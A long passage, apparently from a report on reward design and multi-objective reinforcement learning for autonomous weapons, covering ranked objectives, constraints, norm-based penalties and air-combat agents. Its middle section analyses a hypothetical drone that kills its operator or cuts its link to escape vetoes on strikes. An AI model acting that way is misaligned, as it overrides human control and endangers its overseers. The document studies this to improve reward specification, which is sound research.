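Skalse and Abate refute a narrower claim than the one in *Reward is enough*, which is that a scalar reward can represent aversion to risk. Their result covers only Markovian rewards, though these are the kind that developers usually write. In the formal set-up of *Reward is enough*, everything the environment sends to the system, including the reward, may depend on the whole history so far.

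The theorem about objectives also applies only to whole rankings of policies. Skalse and Abate note that for any single policy that takes a fixed action in each situation, some Markovian reward makes that policy the best. If B is such a policy, developers could train the system to follow it by giving 1 point whenever the system does what B would do. But they would have to know B already, so they would hardly need training to find it.

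Skalse and Abate focus on how a reward ranks policies because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. The reward therefore has to rank imperfect policies correctly too.

### Rewards with memory

A single reward can select B if the system keeps a running total for each objective. The reward is 0 during the mission, and at the end it equals the lower of the two totals. B gets 4, while A, C and the coin toss each get 0.

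This does not contradict the theorem, because the final reward depends on everything the system earned earlier. Suppose the system reaches the same place with the same amount of fuel in two missions, and can now earn either 3 more points for the mission or 3 more for protection. If its totals so far are 4 for the mission and 0 for protection, it should choose protection, which raises the lower total from 0 to 3. If the totals are reversed, it should choose the mission. Without a record of the totals, the system cannot distinguish these situations, so it cannot learn to act differently in them.

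Q-learning also needs a record of past rewards, because its update works only if the value of a mission is the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose a mission is valued by the lower of its two scores, and it earns (4, 0) in its first half and (0, 4) in its second. Each half is worth 0, but the whole mission earns (4, 4) and is worth 4. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues describe fixing this by adding past rewards to the system's description of its situation.

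With enough memory, a single reward can express an expected scalarised return. But no amount of memory lets it rank the coin toss above both A and C, because the coin toss would still get the average of their returns. The criterion that a single reward can express is also the better match for the law, which supports the case for using one. However, to calculate the final reward, developers have to define both objectives, measure them separately and keep a running total of each throughout the mission, which is much of the work of a multi-objective design.

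Skalse and Abate allow a similar exception to their theorem about risk. If an environment branches like a tree, so that each situation can arise in only one way, the situation contains a record of the past. A scalar reward can then express any attitude to risk. They doubt this is very useful, because developers would need to know the environment in detail, and the same reward would produce different behaviour elsewhere.

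Memory does not solve every problem, because some requirements concern what a system could do rather than what it has done. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if they discover that the harm would be excessive, so a system should presumably always remain able to do so. Skalse and Abate call such requirements modal. Their example is always being able to return to the start.

An ordinary reward can provably express a modal requirement in any one known environment, but no ordinary reward can do so in every environment unless the requirement is empty. Splitting the reward into several objectives would not obviously help, because each objective would still score what the system did.

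### Very large weights

A strict ranking of aims seems to be the clearest case against a single reward, but there is a practical way round it, which is to give the higher aim an enormous weight. Suppose the higher aim is never to attack people who have surrendered, and a policy's score on it is the share of its missions with no such attack. The lower aim is a mission score from 0 to 10. Suppose also that when two policies differ on the higher aim, they differ by at least 0.001, or one mission in a thousand. A policy can gain at most 10 on the mission, so the weight W on the higher aim must satisfy:

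W × 0.001 > 10

The weight W on the first score has to be above 10,000 for a policy that scores (1, 0), which never attacks people who have surrendered, to beat one that scores (0.999, 10). At a weight of 5,000, the first policy gets 5,000 and the second gets 5,005. At a weight of 20,000, the first gets 20,000 and the second gets 19,990.

A problem with a finite number of situations and actions has a finite number of policies that take a fixed action in each situation. There is therefore a smallest nonzero difference between those policies on the higher aim, and a large enough weight on that aim makes the best policy under the single reward the same as the best policy under the strict ranking. A single reward works well for a developer who needs only the best policy and can be confident of finding it.

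The weighted reward does not reproduce the rest of the ranking. Policies that sometimes act at random can differ by much less than 0.001 on the first score. Suppose one of them attacks surrendered people in one mission in ten thousand and scores (0.9999, 10). The strict ranking places it below a policy that scores (1, 0). At a weight of 20,000, it gets 20,008 and the other policy gets 20,000, so the order is reversed. If training stops before it reaches the best policy, the system could end up with either of these.

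Developers also have to know the smallest difference and the largest possible mission score in advance. A weight that is large enough for one set of missions may be too small for the next, just as the penalty of 200 failed once someone assigned a mission worth 300. A huge weight can also make learning harder. With a weight of 20,000, an error of 0.05 per cent in the estimate for the higher aim changes the total by 10 points, as much as the full range of the mission score. The system may then struggle to tell a good way of completing the mission from a bad one.

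More expressive kinds of goal can be harder to train a system on. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways to specify an objective, including scalar rewards, multi-objective rewards and logical formulas. They argue that none is both expressive enough to replace the others and easy to optimise with current techniques. Some can express every goal that the rest can, but they suspect that no general method could train a system on these. That is a fair reason to keep a scalar reward where it works, and methods for training on ranked or limited objectives face the same difficulty.

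### Changing and explaining the trade-off

Keeping objectives separate has practical advantages even when a single reward can express the goal. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that learned from one reward covering travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If fuel becomes much more expensive, its developers have to change the reward and train the car again. If the car had learned about each objective separately and prepared policies for different weightings, the developers could switch to a more economical policy immediately. Military priorities also change, sometimes from one mission to the next, and retraining a weapon between missions is unlikely to be practical.

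Separate objectives can also make a decision easier to explain. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a household robot that crashes into a vase. A robot with a scalar reward can report only that swerving would have lowered its estimated value by, say, 3.451. A robot with separate estimates could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the probability of running into the family dog by 0.5 per cent. Its owners could work out whether the robot had overestimated the risk to the dog or its designers had given that risk too much weight.

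Developers can record harm and mission success separately during tests even if they train the system with a scalar reward. Those records would show what the system did, but not how much harm or mission success it predicted for the options it rejected. The system could provide those predictions only if it had also learned a separate estimate for each objective, which would effectively give it a vector reward.

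Vamplew and colleagues suggest that separate estimates, combined with methods for measuring uncertainty, could also let a system recognise a trade-off unlike any in its training and then hand the decision to a person or shut down safely. Their example is a parrot loose in an automated factory whose software has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, there may be no time to ask anyone. A weapon could have the same problem, though it can often break off an attack more easily than a factory can stop a machine.

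### The drone that lost points to a veto

In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference. He said the drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator had to approve each strike. According to Hamilton, the drone killed the operator because the operator sometimes refused strikes that would have earned it points.

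No such simulation took place. Hamilton later told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had described a thought experiment from outside the military, according to notes published by the podcast Law and the Future of War. He said that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The story is therefore evidence only of what one official thought a drone might do.

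The drone scenario is still a useful example of a badly chosen reward. Suppose the drone gets 10 points for each site it destroys, finds ten sites, and has an operator who would veto three of the strikes. It scores 70 if it obeys, but 100 if it can silence the operator and strike all ten. Each veto it obeys lowers its score by 10 points, and the reward gives it no points for obeying that would offset the loss.

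Adding a separate objective for obedience does not solve the problem if it only gives −1 for every veto that the drone ignores, because the number of ignored vetoes is a poor proxy for human control. The obedient drone then scores (70, 0). A drone that silences the operator before any veto arrives has ignored none, so it scores (100, 0). It does better on the mission and equally well on obedience, so it wins under any linear weighting that gives the mission some weight, and under a strict ranking that puts obedience first.

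Developers could add an objective for the operator's safety, but if they thought of that, they could also put an equally heavy penalty for harming the operator into a single reward. Either version would still let the drone cut its communications link, which it also did in some reports of the story.

Changing what earns points would do more. If the drone scores only for strikes that the operator has approved, it gains nothing by silencing the operator, as long as silence does not count as approval. This solution needs only a single reward, but it is incomplete because the drone could still score more by making doubtful targets look clear to the operator. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the AI Alignment Problem* (Hartridge and Walker-Munro, 2025) uses Hamilton's story to introduce the difficulty of specifying goals for autonomous weapons, and it also warns that apparently simple solutions may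 not be effective.

Separate scores might have helped the drone's testers. If its mission score had jumped to 100 just as the number of vetoes fell to zero, they would have had good reason to investigate. But they would have seen this only if someone had decided to count the vetoes the operator issued as well as the ones the drone ignored.

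## How can a system be trained on several objectives?

Developers who keep objectives separate still have to decide how to combine them. They can train a range of policies and let someone choose among them afterward. They can also decide before training by setting a limit on one objective, ranking the objectives, or writing rules and counting how often the system breaks them.

### The multi-objective Markov decision process

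A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a system that observes its situation, acts and receives a reward. In a multi-objective Markov decision process, the reward is a list. The model has five parts:

⟨S, Act, P, R, γ⟩

S is the set of possible situations and Act is the set of actions. P gives the probability of reaching each new situation from the current one after a given action, and this probability doesn't depend on what happened earlier. R gives a list of rewards at each step, one per objective, and γ is the discount factor.

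In the fuel truck case, S would cover the positions of the truck and the bystanders, and the time left. Act would contain striking the truck and following it. P would include the chance that the truck turns into a side street, and R would give one number for the mission and another for harm to bystanders.

Every policy π has an average return on each objective i:

V_i(π) = E[r_i,1 + γ r_i,2 + γ² r_i,3 + …]

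where r_i,t is the reward on objective i at step t, and E is the average over many episodes. With one objective, the best policy is the one with the highest V. With two, the model does not say whether (10, 0) is better than (0, 10), so developers have to add a rule that does.

The earlier policies A, B and C show how much that rule matters. On every mission, A scores 10 for the mission and 0 for protecting civilians, B scores 4 on both, and C scores 0 for the mission and 10 for protecting civilians. The table assumes that training finds the best policy and that the system may choose at random between policies before each mission.

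| What developers specify | What the system learns | Average scores | Missions with no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A range of linear weightings | A or C, depending on the weights | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | All or none |
| Protection of at least 3 on average, then the most mission success | A on 70% of missions, C on 30% | (7, 3) | 70% |
| Protection of at least 3 on every mission, then the most mission success | B | (4, 4) | None |
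| Protection strictly first | C | (0, 10) | None |
| A rule against missions with protection below 3, ranked above the mission | B | (4, 4) | None |

### Training a range of policies

If developers leave the choice of trade-off between objectives until after training, they train a set of policies at different points along the Pareto front, and someone picks one before each mission.

The simplest way to build the set is to train one policy for each of many linear weightings, but this soon takes a lot of computation. If the weights go up in steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide them between two objectives, 66 between three and 1,001 between five. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers who want a strict priority have to try extreme weights by hand, with no guarantee that the result protects the higher-priority objective.

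Convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008, handles all linear weightings in one computation. Q-learning keeps one estimate for each action in each situation, whereas convex hull value iteration keeps a set of lists, one for each way of continuing that would be best under some weighting. With A, B and C, it would keep (10, 0) and (0, 10) and discard (4, 4), because B is not best under any weighting.

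Developers can also train one policy that takes the objectives' weights as an input, alongside the situation. They vary these weights from episode to episode, so the policy learns to act differently depending on them. A single network then covers the whole range of weights, including values not used in training. But if developers combine the objectives linearly, this policy will still behave like A or C whatever the weights are.

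Some methods keep the whole Pareto front, including the concave parts, and could find B. They can still discard B if they compare average scores and allow random choices, because the coin toss between A and C then has a better average score than B. To keep B, developers have to compare results within single missions.

For a small problem with known probabilities, convex hull value iteration provably finds a best policy for every linear weighting. Neural networks only approximate the Pareto front. A gap in the approximation means either that no compromise exists there or that training missed one, and developers may be unable to tell which.

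A policy on the Pareto front can also be unlawful, as A may be, and developers would have to remove it before offering anyone a choice. Switching policies partway through a plan can also cause problems. Hayes and colleagues describe governments choosing between precomputed plans for buying military equipment, where switching plans can be costly and leave forces unbalanced for a time. A drone that changes policy halfway through a mission could likewise end up in a situation that neither policy handles well.

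### Setting a limit

In a constrained Markov decision process, the system maximises one objective while keeping another within a limit. For example:

maximise V_mission(π), subject to V_protection(π) ≥ 3

A common way to train such a system is to turn the limit into a penalty whose size changes during training:

mission + λ × (protection − 3)

Training raises λ while average protection is below 3 and lowers it while protection is above 3. A scores 10 − 3λ, B scores 4 + λ and C scores 7λ. A is best when λ is below 1, and C when it is above 1. At exactly 1, A and C both score 7, and B scores 5. Training can therefore swing between A and C without settling on B. The mixture that just meets the limit follows A on 70% of missions and C on 30%, and averages (7, 3).

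This mixture solves the problem as the developers wrote it, because no other mixture of the three policies scores as high on the mission while meeting the limit. But civilians get no protection in 70% of missions, and each attack is judged separately under the law.

If a limit applies to every mission, it rules out A and any mixture that includes A. B meets the limit and scores better than C on the mission, so the system learns B.

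Banning random choices would also produce B here, even with a limit on the average, but only because the example is so simple. If fog covers the target area on 30% of missions, a policy that always acts like C in fog and like A in clear weather makes no random choices, yet it also averages (7, 3) because the weather determines how often it acts like each.

According to Qiu and colleagues, constrained policy optimisation also keeps the policy within its limit, but it does so by solving a separate problem at every update, which requires a lot of computation and accurate estimates of cost. Control barrier functions can formally guarantee that a system stays out of a set of unsafe situations, but designers need a good model of how the system moves.

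Constrained methods can fail when limits conflict. Suppose developers require at least 3 for protection and at least 5 for the mission on every mission. None of A, B and C meets both limits, and the goal includes no rule for which limit to relax. Qiu and colleagues identify this lack of a priority order as a weakness of constrained methods.

A fixed limit also fits proportionality imperfectly, because the harm the law permits depends on the military advantage of each attack.

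### Ranking the objectives

In a lexicographic order, the second objective only breaks ties on the first. If protection comes first, the system chooses policy C, which scores 10 on protection, and abandons the mission. It would do so even if another policy scored 10 on the mission and 9.99 on protection.

Developers can avoid this by counting protection only up to a threshold of 3 on each mission. A then scores 0 on protection, and B and C both score 3. B wins the tie because it has the higher mission score. The threshold has to apply to each mission separately. If it applied to average protection, the 70/30 mixture would tie with B and C at 3 and win with a mission score of 7.

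Another version lets the higher objective fall short of its best value by up to a set amount, called slack. The best protection score is 10, so a slack of 6 allows both B and C, and the system chooses B for its higher mission score if it cannot mix policies. Some slack is usually necessary because the system works with learned estimates, which almost never tie. If it estimates protection at 3.98 for one action and 4.01 for another, under a strict ranking it picks the second regardless of their mission scores.

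When there are only a few actions, the system can learn to estimate separately how well each action does on each objective. It drops every action that does too badly on the first objective, then picks the best of the rest on the second. This does not work directly for continuous choices, such as an angle of turn, because the system cannot list every option.

### The axioms behind a strict ranking

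A strict ranking can seem irrational because it gives up any amount of mission success for the smallest gain in protection. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, instead derive it from conditions on how someone compares gambles. They start from four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
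- Transitivity: someone who prefers p to q and q to r also prefers p to r.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Anyone who meets all four axioms acts as if maximising the average of a single number. In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved that without the continuity axiom, preferences take the form of a list of numbers in strict order of priority, which has only one entry in the ordinary case.

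Shakerinava and colleagues give a simple condition that breaks continuity, which they call Safety First. Under this condition, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Suppose that outcome is an attack on people who have surrendered, and a system can choose between a minor mission with no risk and a valuable one with some risk of that attack. Continuity requires the two to be equally good at some level of risk, perhaps one in a million. Under Safety First, the valuable mission is better at zero risk and worse at any risk above zero, so no level of risk makes them equal.

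If continuity still holds among safe outcomes, only two numbers are needed. Let α and β be the probabilities that two gambles avoid the unsafe outcome, and let p and q be what each offers if it does. Then:

(α, p) is at least as good as (β, q) if α > β, or if α = β and p is at least as good as q

To extend this to decisions over time, Shakerinava and colleagues add a memorylessness axiom, under which past events do not change preferences about the future unless they end the episode. The value of an event e followed by a sequence τ is then:

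u(e, τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) u(τ)

Here u and r are lists, and Γ is a grid of numbers that replaces the discount factor. The entries of Γ above the diagonal are zero, so a lower objective cannot affect the value of a higher one.

Memorylessness suits a prohibition that applies separately to each attack, but not a threshold of 3 per mission, because the right choice under that threshold depends on how much protection the system has already accumulated. The axioms cover such a threshold only if developers treat the result of the whole mission as a single event.

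Shakerinava and colleagues claim that their kind of process has an advantage over constrained ones. They prove that when it is finite and suitably discounted, some policy with no random choices is best from every starting situation. Under a constraint, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where missions usually start.

They attribute the difference to independence, which constrained processes violate. For example, if average protection must be at least 3, C is better than A, because A breaks the limit. An equal mixture of A and C averages (5, 5), while C mixed with itself is still (0, 10). Both meet the limit and the mixture of A and C is better, so mixing each option equally with C has reversed the preference.

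The contrast matters mainly for limits on averages that allow some risk. In another example from the same paper, a system has to reach a target on the far side of an unsafe region. A penalty for risk or a limit above zero can produce a short route through the region. A limit of zero produces the same route around the region as a strict ranking. If no route is completely safe, no route can meet the zero limit, but the ranking still gives the route with the least risk.

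Policy C makes no random choices but abandons every mission, so avoiding random choices is not enough to make a policy useful. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict rankings suit only objectives that nobody should trade off, and that such objectives may be less common in practice. They add that a simpler scalar reward may be enough in a known and fixed environment.

### LPPG-RL

Qiu and colleagues designed LPPG-RL to train on ranked objectives when actions are continuous. A neural network's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise that objective fastest. LPPG-RL calculates a gradient g_i for each objective, then looks for the direction d closest to the gradient of the lowest one that meets this condition for every higher objective i:

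g_i · d ≥ 0

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the total is negative, the update would lower objective i.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, the gradient for protection is (1, 0), and the gradient for the mission is (−1, 1). Following the mission gradient would lower protection, because the dot product of the two gradients is negative (1 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −1). LPPG-RL removes the component that lowers protection, (−1, 0), which leaves (0, 1). A small step in that direction improves mission performance and leaves protection roughly unchanged.

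At each update, LPPG-RL picks a random cut-off and ignores every objective ranked below it, because training that always started from the lowest objective could neglect the higher ones. Qiu and colleagues call this method subproblem exploration. They prove that training converges to a lexicographic optimum under assumptions about smoothness and step size, but the optimum may be only local, meaning that no small change improves it.

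LPPG-RL was tested mainly in a simple two-dimensional navigation environment, where a point has to stay inside a square map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal behind it, in that order of priority. The table gives average results over ten training runs for LPPG-RL with and without subproblem exploration, and for two earlier lexicographic methods, LPA and LPPO.

| Method | Staying on the map (maximum 100) | Avoiding the obstacle (0 is best) | Reaching the goal |
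|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| LPPO | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without subproblem exploration | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method avoided the obstacle, but it scored 42% lower than LPPO on the goal. With two goals ranked by priority, the full method reached both, while the version without subproblem exploration reached only the lower-priority goal.

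But the full method also had the lowest score on the highest priority, staying on the map. Under a strict ranking of these averages, 100 beats 98 regardless of the other columns, so all three rivals would rank above it. Qiu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to leftover randomness from training and count the objective as met. That may be sensible, but it amounts to allowing a tolerance when the experiments had set the formal slack to zero.

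The same thing happened with a simulated humanoid that had to stay upright, move forward and save effort, in that order. LPPG-RL scored 108 for moving forward, against 62 for ordinary training on a weighted sum, and it used less effort. On staying upright, the top priority, LPPG-RL scored 543 and the weighted sum scored 571. Scores varied enough between runs that this difference may be chance, but the test gives no evidence that ranking improved the objective ranked first.

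### LexiSafe

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy from recordings instead of by trial and error, which matters where a mistake during training could hurt someone. It first trains the policy to keep a safety cost low. It then trains the same network to raise the reward, with a penalty that grows if the cost exceeds its limit. In both stages, the policy has to stay close to the behaviour in the recordings.

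The tests used simulated tasks from a public benchmark. In Safety Gymnasium, jointed bodies such as a swimmer and a four-legged "ant" must move while limiting a safety cost. In Bullet Safety Gym, simple balls, cars, ants and a drone run or circle. The table compares LexiSafe with two other methods, FISOR and LSPC-O. It gives each cost as a fraction of the permitted limit, so a value below 1 counts as safe.

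| Method | Safety Gymnasium: reward | Safety Gymnasium: cost | Bullet Safety Gym: reward | Bullet Safety Gym: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

All three methods stayed below the cost limit on all 12 tasks. LexiSafe earned the highest average reward but also had the highest average cost. FISOR would rank first if safety took strict priority. Yang and colleagues treat every cost below the limit as equally good, so LexiSafe applies a safety threshold, despite its name. The threshold applies to the average of 250 test runs, so many runs on the swimmer task could have had costs above 1 even though the average was 0.92.

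Yang and colleagues tested a version for several safety costs in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. It reduced crashes first, then speeding, and then raised the reward. It also worked when speeding came before crashes. For comparison, they tried weighted sums that weighted crashes 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 times as heavily as speeding, but none produced a satisfactory policy.

The theory gives a weaker assurance for the finished policy than for the first stage. Yang and colleagues prove that after the first stage, average cost is unlikely to exceed the limit by more than an error that halves with about four times as much data. The second stage changes the same network. They assume it keeps what it learned about safety, and the penalty is meant to discourage forgetting. The proof also requires recordings that cover the situations the new policy will reach, which they acknowledge may be hard to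 check.

### Norms as ranked objectives

A score for protection does not show which rule a system broke. Researchers at TU Wien have developed a way to make each rule, or norm, a separate objective. They built on a 2019 technique called the restraining bolt, which gives a system extra reward whenever its behaviour satisfies a formula in temporal logic. Such formulas can express conditions such as "always" and "until".

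Giving a system bonuses for following conditional rules causes problems. Suppose a car must stop if a pedestrian is at a crossing. The car logically satisfies this rule whenever no pedestrian is there, so it can collect bonuses by driving around empty streets and never finishing its journey. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) therefore replaces bonuses for compliance with penalties for violations.

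The system needs a memory to detect violations of rules that unfold over time. For example, Article 57's duty to suspend an attack could be written as a rule with a trigger (discovering that the harm would be excessive), a required act (suspending the attack) and a deadline (before the weapon is released). A small program called an automaton tracks whether the trigger has occurred and whether the deadline has passed. Developers add the automaton's state to the system's description of its situation.

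*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, a paper by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan at the 2025 IJCAI conference on AI, describes the Ordered Normative Restraining Bolt, which gives each norm its own entry in a vector reward. The entry is −1 when the system breaks the norm and 0 otherwise. The ordinary task has an entry too. Developers rank the norms, and an algorithm based on convex hull value iteration finds penalties large enough to enforce the ranking. Because the system learns a separate estimate for each norm, developers can switch a norm off by setting its weight to zero.

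Suppose the norm forbids missions with protection below 3. A violates it every time, and B and C never do. With a penalty of r per violation, A scores 10 − r, B scores 4 and C scores 0, so B scores highest for any r above 6. Linear weighting can now select B, which it could not do before, because the developers have changed what the system measures. Protection above 3 no longer adds to the score, so C has lost its advantage over B.

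If the norms never conflict, an optimal policy provably keeps the discounted number of violations of each norm as low as possible. But discounting makes later violations count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation 20 steps away counts 0.12 times as much as one now, so two violations at that point count for less than one now. Unless developers set the discount factor close to 1, a policy could meet this guarantee by delaying violations, even if it commits more of them in total.

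Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) describes a test in which a system gathered resources on a grid. The system had to avoid dangerous areas and reach a market by a deadline, and meeting the deadline ranked above avoiding danger. It could not leave its starting area without crossing a dangerous one, so it crossed once. Later, it avoided a second crossing that would have earned it more resources.

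The weight-finding algorithm works only for fairly small problems. For larger ones, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler train neural networks and try different penalty values to find suitable ones (*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, 2026). They test this method in the arcade game Pac-Man.

They also criticized strict ranking. If there is always some risk of breaking the top norm, a system may ignore its lower norms and its task to reduce that risk very slightly. Almost any attack carries some risk of mistaking a civilian for a combatant, so a weapon that puts avoiding that mistake strictly first would almost never fire, even though the law does not demand that degree of certainty.

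The 2026 paper proposes a softer ranking, in which a large improvement on a lower norm can outweigh a tiny loss on a higher one. This avoids the paralysis but allows some of the trade-offs that a ranking is supposed to prevent. In a weapon, it might be suitable for handling the risk of honest mistakes, but not for deciding whether to attack someone the system has already recognised as surrendering. Developers could instead remove that attack from the available actions.

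Both versions assume that the system has accurate information about the facts of each situation. Neufeld and colleagues concede in the 2026 paper that this is a strong assumption in many real problems, and suggest that object detection could supply the information. A norm against attacking people who have surrendered would then be only as reliable as the software's ability to recognise surrender.

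### When improving one objective damages another

Training can fail even when the objectives are compatible. Developers often train language models on several rewards at once, for example to give answers that are correct, short and clear. Lu and Jiang (2026) found in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* that training often improves the easier objectives while the others get worse. They call this cross-objective interference.

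One study compared nine ways of combining objectives, including linear weighting and penalties that adjust to a limit. On a maths test, eight of them made a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, more concise and clearer but less accurate, and the model failed to learn with the ninth. With the same procedure on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a newer model of similar size, only linear weighting showed interference. Accuracy fell for all but one of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

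Lu and Jiang explain part of this with a formula. Let s be the combined score and r_m the reward on objective m. After a small training step of size η:

change in average r_m ≈ η × Cov(r_m, s)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with a high r_m tend to have a high s. If the covariance is negative, training lowers objective m while raising the combined score.

The formula also explains why linear weighting flips between A and C. Suppose a system follows each half the time, and the weights are 0.51 for the mission and 0.49 for protection. The variance of the protection score is 25, and its covariance with the mission score is −25. Its covariance with the combined score is therefore 0.49 × 25 − 0.51 × 25 = −0.5, so the next step lowers protection by making the system follow A slightly more often. Later steps continue in the same direction.

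Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. This reduces interference but does not remove it. On the maths test, accuracy fell by 0.101 from its peak instead of 0.149, and ended at 0.435 instead of 0.358 with linear weighting. On a programming test, the fall was 0.090 instead of 0.141.

The formula predicts only the next step, so it cannot explain why interference harms some models more than others. Lu and Jiang suggest that one cause may be that training stalls when a model gives the best answer very little probability. Interference also appeared when the usual tests showed no strong conflict between the objectives' gradients. MGDA, one of the methods that lost accuracy, looks for an update that improves every objective at once. LPPG-RL was not among the nine methods, but it also relies on estimated gradients, so its protection for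 higher-priority objectives may be less dependable in practice than in theory.

These results come from language models, and the formula treats a whole answer as a single action. A combat mission involves many actions in sequence, and nobody has shown that interference would be as common there. The differences between such similar language models are still a reason for caution. If developers retrain a system from a different starting network, they can't assume that the same objectives and training method will protect civilians as well as before.

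## What has been built for military use?

Very little public work trains a combat agent on a legal or humanitarian objective. Most published agents fly simulated aircraft, and their developers add several military aims into one reward. Two researchers in Sweden have built agents whose priorities a person can change after training, but intended them as opponents for trainee pilots. The roboticist Ronald Arkin instead designed a separate component to block unlawful attacks, even if the rest of the system selects them.

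### Air combat with one reward

Air combat is a popular test for reinforcement learning. In 2020, a trained program beat an F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights at AlphaDogfight, a contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. More recent work often involves several aircraft. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues trained teams of agents to fight at close range on a flat map. Some of the researchers work for armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agents also control roll, pitch, yaw and throttle.

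*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2026) simulates missile fights beyond visual range. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (Fu and Yang, 2026) trains an unarmed reconnaissance drone to reach an area without being detected. All four designs combine their objectives into a single number.

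| Design | What raises the reward | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Selmonaj and colleagues, policy for fighting | Destroying an enemy aircraft, especially from behind | Being destroyed, destroying a friendly aircraft, leaving the map |
| *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | Getting behind an enemy aircraft, and destroying it from there | Crashing, leaving the map, being destroyed, firing a shot |
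| Li and colleagues | Winning, and pointing the aircraft at a nearby enemy | Losing, and having an enemy missile close by |
| Fu and Yang | Making progress towards the target area | Nearing a threat, leaving the permitted area, failing the mission |

Many of these terms are proxies for winning. An aircraft behind its opponent can usually shoot without being shot at, so a good position makes a kill more likely. Li and colleagues rewarded more than the final result because they expected training on that alone to be slow and unstable. They chose the weights on their three terms by experiment and then kept them fixed.

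Fu and Yang acknowledge that completing a mission efficiently conflicts with surviving it. They trained separate networks for safe cruising, avoiding detection and breaking through enemy defences. A controller hands the drone to whichever network estimates the greatest advantage from its next action. This divides the mission by situation rather than by objective, so speed and safety are still combined into one number. The drone succeeded in 88% of simulated missions and was exposed to the enemy an average of 0.24 times per mission. Those figures do not show how much speed it gave up to stay hidden.

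Selmonaj and colleagues wanted an aircraft that destroys two opponents and then flies off the map to end with a negative total reward, so they made the penalty for leaving the map larger than the most it could earn from two kills. A third kill could still bring the total above zero. The penalty for leaving the map is also larger than the one for shooting down a friendly aircraft, because agents may leave the map only rarely and a small penalty might then have little effect on training. The penalties therefore don't reflect how bad each event would be in a real battle. For example, an agent that destroys two enemies and one friendly aircraft never gets a negative total from those three events.

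A separate commander policy assigns each aircraft either to escape or to attack a specific opponent. Its reward has no penalty for friendly fire. If the commander sends aircraft into a crowded fight, only the earlier training of the policies that fly them discourages friendly fire.

None of the terms in the table represents civilians, surrender or restraint in the legal sense. The penalty for each shot comes closest to restraint, but it is the same for every target, so it encourages the agent to save ammunition rather than protect people.

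Selmonaj and colleagues also wanted to encourage efficient use of ammunition, but their formula, as printed, gives a larger reward for a kill when the aircraft has less ammunition left, which would encourage waste. This may be a misprint, but a similar mistake in a term for civilian harm would train a system to cause more of it.

The simulation by Selmonaj and colleagues contains only friendly and enemy aircraft, so a penalty for harming civilians would never apply. Leaving civilians out is understandable in a study of tactics, but real airspace can also contain airliners and parachutists. A Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, and Article 42 of Additional Protocol I protects aircrew who parachute from an aircraft in distress. Developers would have to add airliners and parachutists to the simulator before they could train agents to spare them.

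### An agent with adjustable priorities

Johan Källström (Linköping University and the aircraft maker Saab) and Fredrik Heintz (Linköping University) wanted better simulated opponents for trainee fighter pilots. Scripting such opponents by hand is slow and expensive. Ordinary reinforcement learning can replace the script, but the resulting agent behaves the same way against a beginner as against an experienced pilot.

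Källström and Heintz, in *Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent to act on many different priorities. At each step, the simulator lists events, such as collecting an item or hitting a car. The agent multiplies each event by a weight and adds the results. Its network takes the weights as input, so a person can change the agent's behaviour after training by entering different weights.

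They tested this in two gridworlds, which are simple simulations on a grid of squares. In one, the agent collected coloured items while a second agent went only for the three red ones. The agent took an average of 1.43 red items when the weights penalised it for the second agent's success, and 0.69 when they rewarded it for that success. It took only 0.06 when the weights also gave red items no value. The same trained agent could therefore compete for the red items or leave them to the second agent, depending on the weights.

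The other gridworld tested risk-taking. The agent had to collect two items on opposite sides of a road. It could save time by crossing, but a traffic rule forbade walking on the road, and cars might hit it. The table shows averages over 10,000 episodes for each set of weights.

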